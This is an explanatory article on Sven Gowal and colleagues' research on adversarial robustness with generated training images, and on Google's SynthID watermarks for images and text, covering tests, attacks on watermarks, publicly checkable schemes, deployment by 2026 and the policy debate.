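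In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) overturned that finding by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Averaging works somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network, so it helps most when those versions are all good and less when robust accuracy is falling. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, makes averaging more useful by preventing that fall. With CutMix and weight averaging, they reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside data, 2.93 points above the 2020 result. MixUp, which blends two whole images, helped much less.

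A modified copy still resembles its original, however, so it adds little that is new. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues instead used new images from a generative model. They trained this model and an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then used the classifier to label the generated images. Finally, they trained a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images.

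Even unrealistic images can improve robustness. In one test, the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew 100,000 samples per class. The samples were extremely blurry, but making them a fifth of each training batch raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

Gowal and colleagues derived conditions under which generated images are as good as real ones. For a network of unlimited capacity, there are three:

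- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generative model never produces an adversarial example for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

None of these requires most of the images to look real. A smaller network has less capacity to spare for unrealistic images, so it needs generated images that are close to the real ones. The researchers tested this with training images of which 99% were Gaussian blurs and 1% resembled the test images. The largest network scored 17.37 points higher than the smallest.

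The conditions are stricter than practice requires. An ordinary classifier with only 74.47% accuracy still supplied labels good enough to beat the previous best result. The choice of generative model mattered more. A million images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, raised a mid-sized network from 54.44% to 60.73%. With 100 million, the largest network reached 66.10%, more than the 2020 network had achieved with outside photographs. Generated images were useful because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection over offensive pictures. The gain on ImageNet was only 0.86 points.

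Both papers grew out of the preprint *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which combined CutMix with a million generated images and reached 64.20%. With outside photographs instead of generated images, its best network reached 66.56%.

### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, the best networks from the 2020 and 2021 work ranked 11th to 13th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. All ten entries above them extend the 2021 idea of using generated images, either directly or through a network they build on. Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million images from a better diffusion model. Others then improved the network's architecture and reached 71.07% with the same number of images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million images and chose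 the network's size to suit the computing budget.

The table shows the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench records for each network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Network | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's, 2017 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | none | 86.28 | 52.84 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
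| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Progress on this list seems to have stalled. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson's first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best result on RobustBench is 42.66%.

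Robustness is also still hard to measure. Bartoldson's network with an add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the add-on lowered this to 73.10%, below the network's score without it.

### The remaining gap to people

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how much larger networks and more data could improve robustness. They fitted formulas to results from over 200 combinations of network and training set and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics chips used in 2024. That is almost a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the prediction extends far beyond their data. It also assumes current methods, and the researchers call for more efficient ones.

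They then showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy came to 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer showed the original object or clearly showed a different one. Without these, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points either way, so invalid images explain why no one reaches 100% but not why networks do worse than people. Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, not human vision.

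In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli suggest a geometric reason for the gap. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. By one measure, real photographs of a given class vary in about 10, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person. The set of them fills so much of the space that almost any picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but even the most robust were still far from human perception. This is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a simplified model.

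### Other kinds of change and other uses of generated images

Like a rotation, a new camera or hospital scanner can change pixel values by far more than 8/255. The training loss doesn't cover such images, so robustness to pixel noise may not carry over to them. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues used more than 85,000 trained models to compare 19 methods for handling such differences between training and test data. Pretraining on other data and augmentation often helped, but the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Ktena, Gowal and colleagues added generated images to the training data for classifiers of tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs. This made the classifiers more accurate and narrowed the differences in performance between patient groups. But a generative model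 can only learn from the patients in its own training data, so it cannot make up for a group missing from that data.

Two other papers deal with limited access to data. BYORL, a method that Gowal and colleagues published in 2021, learns robust image features without labels, which a simple classifier can then use. With only 500 labelled images, it came close to the best robust accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, but it still needed many unlabelled images. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), Ghalebikesabi, Gowal and other researchers trained image generators under a mathematical limit on how much any single training image can influence the result. A classifier trained only on the generated images reached 88.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 51.0% in earlier work. The privacy guarantee does not cover the public images they first trained the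 generator on.

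## Watermarks in public use

SynthID is now a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text, and Gowal's role varies between them. He led the image system with Kohli. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, presents the text system. Gowal is 22nd of the paper's 24 authors. Sumanth Dathathri is first and Kohli last, places that usually go to the people who led the work.

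### SynthID-Text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only how the token is drawn. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a series of scoring functions (g₁, g₂ and so on), each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. Candidate tokens then compete in a knockout tournament.

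Suppose the text so far is "The weather tomorrow will be", and the model draws four candidates: "warm", "cold", "warm" and "dry".

- In the first round, g₁ gives "warm" 0, "cold" 1 and "dry" 1. "Cold" beats one "warm" and "dry" beats the other.
- In the second round, g₂ gives "cold" 1 and "dry" 0, so "cold" becomes the next word.

A random choice settles ties. To check a text, a detector with the key recalculates every token's scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. When two different tokens meet, there is a ¾ chance that at least one has a 1, so watermarked text tends to score higher. When both candidates are the same token, the round adds nothing to the watermark, so the watermark is weak in text that the model could hardly have worded differently, such as a list of the planets. It is also weak in short passages.

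With two candidates in each match, each token's average probability over the possible random scores is the same as it would be without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which increased the time to generate each token by 0.57% on a small open model.

The researchers also tested the watermark on live users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then turned the watermark on in Gemini. The ratings are good evidence that users who rated responses did not notice a loss of quality, but the experiment did not measure how often a detector finds the watermark. The researchers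 tested detection on smaller open models, and they acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing weaken the watermark.

### How the image watermark works

SynthID's image watermark consists of two neural networks. The encoder f takes a finished image x and returns an almost identical image f(x) that contains the mark. The decoder g takes any image and gives a score for whether the mark is present. Gowal and colleagues write the training goal as:

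minimise over f and g the average over (x, τ) of [ loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ]

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ (tau) is a random everyday change, such as a crop, a photo filter or JPEG compression. The first loss is high when the decoder fails to detect the watermark in a changed image, and the second is high when it flags an unwatermarked image. The function d measures how different two images look to a person, so ε here limits the visible difference rather than the change in each pixel value.

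The encoder can also hide a payload, a message of C bits that might identify the model or the customer that produced the image. Quality, robustness and payload size trade off against each other. A larger ε makes the mark easier to recover after an edit but also easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover intact at the same visibility. A signal is easier to hide in the texture of a detailed photograph than in a logo with two flat colours, which has almost no texture. Requiring the mark to be invisible even on such logos lowers robustness overall, so developers may leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

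Some other methods build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality in a single image. Gowal and colleagues add theirs afterwards, mainly for practical reasons. Google has many image models and replaces them often, so built-in marks might require a different detector for each model and version. A mark added afterwards works for all of them, and its payload can record which one made the image. Detection also takes less computation than with some built-in methods, which have to run the image generator backwards to find the mark. This matters because the developers expect websites and search engines to check images far more often than anyone generates them. The disadvantages are a small loss of quality and some extra computation, which they aim to keep below 10% of the generation time.

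### Tests of SynthID-O

In 2025, Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, with seven published models. They marked 10,000 ImageNet photographs and applied 30 common changes, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting of each. They set every model's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average at the harshest settings. The table shows the percentage of marked images detected by SynthID-O and by WAM, an open model from Meta that performed best overall among the seven.

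| Changes | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98 | 90.62 |
| All 30, harshest | 99.72 | 83.37 |
| Noise, harshest | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| Colour, harshest | 100.00 | 84.00 |
| Spatial, harshest | 99.97 | 76.04 |
| Combinations, harshest | 98.06 | 55.96 |

Recovering the payload is harder than detecting the mark. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits, and the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly at random strengths. If bit errors were independent, the decoder would recover the whole payload from only about 57% of images. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images. A developer can also add redundant bits to correct some errors.

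To measure image quality, the researchers collected 10,000 human ratings per model on 1,000 images from Imagen, one of Google's image generators. Half the ratings were of marked images. Raters saw one image at a time and looked for visible flaws. SynthID-O increased the rate of reported flaws the least, followed by VideoSeal-1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp, which resisted noise perfectly, increased it the most. Two models that scored well on automatic quality measures did poorly with human raters, which supports the decision to rely on people.

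The developers ran all these tests themselves and chose the 30 changes. They criticise earlier methods for overlooking simple changes such as small rotations, so their list may favour a model trained with those changes in mind. Even so, a 16-point lead at the harshest settings is unlikely to come from the choice of changes alone. SynthID-O is also not the system that marks Google's own images.

A false positive rate of 0.1% can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million images carry the mark. SynthID-O would find nearly all 10,000 of them but would also flag about 990 unmarked images, so roughly one flag in eleven would be wrong. A service can choose a stricter threshold. Gowal and colleagues recommend setting it by comparing each new image with n unmarked images held back for this purpose:

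p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 held-back unmarked images score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is 0.0005. Flagging only images with p-values at or below 0.0005 keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.05%, provided the held-back images resemble those people upload. The service can also decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

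### Removal, forgery and limited access

Someone who wants to remove a watermark will look for an edit that works. To train against such a person, the developers would have to replace the average over τ with the most damaging change an attacker could find, as in adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues write that this problem "remains largely unsolved". Even the best classifier in the CIFAR-10 results fails on about a quarter of attacked images, which supports their claim. A person removing a watermark also has no fixed limit on pixel changes and may accept some visible damage.

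Independent researchers have found weaknesses in watermarks generally. Citing Zhang and others, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that no known scheme resists removal by an attacker who can inspect the whole system. Forgery, or making an unmarked picture pass as marked, could be just as harmful as removal, because people could dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-made.

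The SynthID team responds that attackers do not have that much access. Because Google keeps the networks private, the team found it sufficient to train against attackers with limited information and computing power. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. They also make each mark depend on the picture, so that copying it to another picture should fail.

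This is a reasonable defence for a private system, but it depends on how Google runs the service. When the team published it in October 2025, only trusted testers could use the verification service. Since October 2026, anyone can submit a file and learn whether the detector finds a mark. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the site imposes daily limits and its terms ban bulk checking by software. These rules make repeated trials slower and more expensive, which fits the team's aim, but a patient attacker now has more information.

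Old images are also harder to protect than new ones. Google can update the decoder, but it cannot change the mark in an image that has already left its servers. If someone finds a flaw in an encoder, every image it has marked may remain vulnerable.

### A watermark that anyone could check

An alternative is to publish the detector in full and use cryptography to prevent forgery. In February 2025, Fairoze and colleagues, with Gowal as the last of five authors, asked whether an image watermark could work this way and still survive everyday edits. Existing methods meet only some of these requirements. C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's history, attaches a digital signature that anyone can check and no one can forge, but it is stored in the file's metadata, which many websites discard. SynthID's mark is in the pixels, so it survives the loss of metadata, but outsiders have to trust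 Google's detector.

The researchers began with a simple scheme that hides a signature in the last binary digit of each colour value. No value changes by more than 1, so the picture looks the same, but even mild compression destroys the signature. Their second scheme uses an embedding e, a short list of numbers that describes what the picture looks like and should barely change when someone crops or compresses it:

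1. The creator computes e from the image and signs it with a secret key, which produces a signature σ (sigma).
2. An ordinary watermark encoder hides both σ and e in the image.
3. To check an image, anyone can extract σ and e, use the public key to confirm that σ is a valid signature of e, and then confirm that e matches a fresh embedding of the image.

A forger would have to break the signature or find a different picture with a matching embedding. Fairoze and colleagues proved that if secure signatures, robust embeddings and a watermark with enough capacity exist, this scheme is robust, publicly checkable and unforgeable up to a small error rate.

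Embeddings are not yet secure enough, although signatures are. The researchers tested leading image-matching models on pairs of related and unrelated pictures. A score of 1 means that the model always rates the related pair as more similar, and 0.5 is chance. One of the best models, SSCD, scored 0.986 on unaltered images. After an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 4/255, it scored 0.057, so it almost always rated the unrelated pair as more similar. The attack could break every model they tested. The danger had already become clear in 2021, when Apple put an image-matching model on users' devices to find known images of child abuse and researchers soon made it match unrelated pictures.

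Better models resisted the attack slightly more, and the researchers hope future models will match human vision closely enough to make the scheme work. But the correlation was weak, and the researchers used only a basic attack, so the models' real resistance is probably lower.

Limited space in the watermark is a smaller obstacle. A compact signature takes about 384 bits, almost three times SynthID-O's payload, and embedding it takes more bits. Fairoze and colleagues suggest storing the data online and hiding only a reference to it in the image, but then no one can check the image when the database is offline. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) still describes their scheme as intractable in practice without more robust embeddings, although other researchers have since proposed publicly checkable watermarks for text.

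The SynthID team also explored keeping embeddings of generated images in an internal database and searching it for matches. They cite BYORL, Gowal's earlier method for learning robust features without labels, as a way to train the embeddings. False matches become more common as the database grows, but requiring both a watermark and a match would make forgery harder, because an attacker would have to get past two systems that fail in different ways.

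### Deployment by late 2026

*SynthID-Image* (October 2025) reported a total of over ten billion watermarked images and video frames. Google put the total at more than 20 billion pieces of content when it added image checks to the Gemini app (*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By May 2026, the total was over 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Google's latest figure is more than 180 billion, plus 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). These totals do not give an exact growth rate because the earliest counts video frames and the later ones count videos.

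On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the SynthID Detector, which checks images, video and audio, was open to everyone. It had previously been a tool for journalists and researchers. Google's product page, *Google SynthID*, lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners, with Apple to join soon.

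Constantin reports that Search, Chrome and the Gemini app now handle more than a million checks a day. Between May and October, the total of marked images and videos grew by about half a billion a day, so people check only a tiny fraction of what Google and its partners mark. For the watermark to affect what most people see, websites would have to run the detector automatically and display the result, as the SynthID team expects them to.

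Companies use different watermarks for text. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that Anthropic's text watermark is based on SynthID, while OpenAI has developed its own, called textGrain. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its detector. When set to flag no more than 1% of unmarked passages, it catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

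### The debate over marking at scale

The case for marking all AI-made content is that a shared watermark becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Gowal and colleagues argue that its promise against misinformation comes from this consistent use. Suppose half of the images people check are AI-made and the detector makes no errors. If 60% of the AI-made images carry the watermark, an image without it still has a 29% chance of being AI-made. If 90% carry it, the chance falls to 9%.

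People who want to deceive others can choose a generator that adds no mark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which anyone can download and run. The share of deliberately deceptive images that carry a mark may therefore stay low however many companies adopt watermarking. This is the most serious objection to relying on watermarks against misinformation. It matters less when the aim is to label the output of ordinary users, who have no reason to avoid the mark.

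The detector can also create false confidence. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) warned in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that it worked mainly on content from Google's own services. The new partners have narrowed that gap but not closed it. The detector's website now states that it is "not a general AI detector". According to Rijo, its FAQ says that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI and that the detector can, very rarely, flag unmarked content, but Google publishes no accuracy rates there. A positive result can also mislead because it does not distinguish images made by AI from images edited with it, so a news photograph with one small AI edit could get the same label as one generated entirely by AI.

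According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way. OpenAI is introducing its text watermark in response, although it calls the technology early and significantly limited. Its own tests show that moderate editing can make a text unidentifiable, even if the text complied with the rule when OpenAI generated it.

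In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal and colleagues state that "watermarking in itself does not solve the provenance problem". They treat provenance, or where an item came from, as a broader question than whether AI made it. They want watermarks to work alongside C2PA and other tools, with all the major companies and governments taking part and the results visible to the public. They say this will take policy and cooperation as well as better technology, but do not propose particular laws or explain how to bring in the developers of open models.
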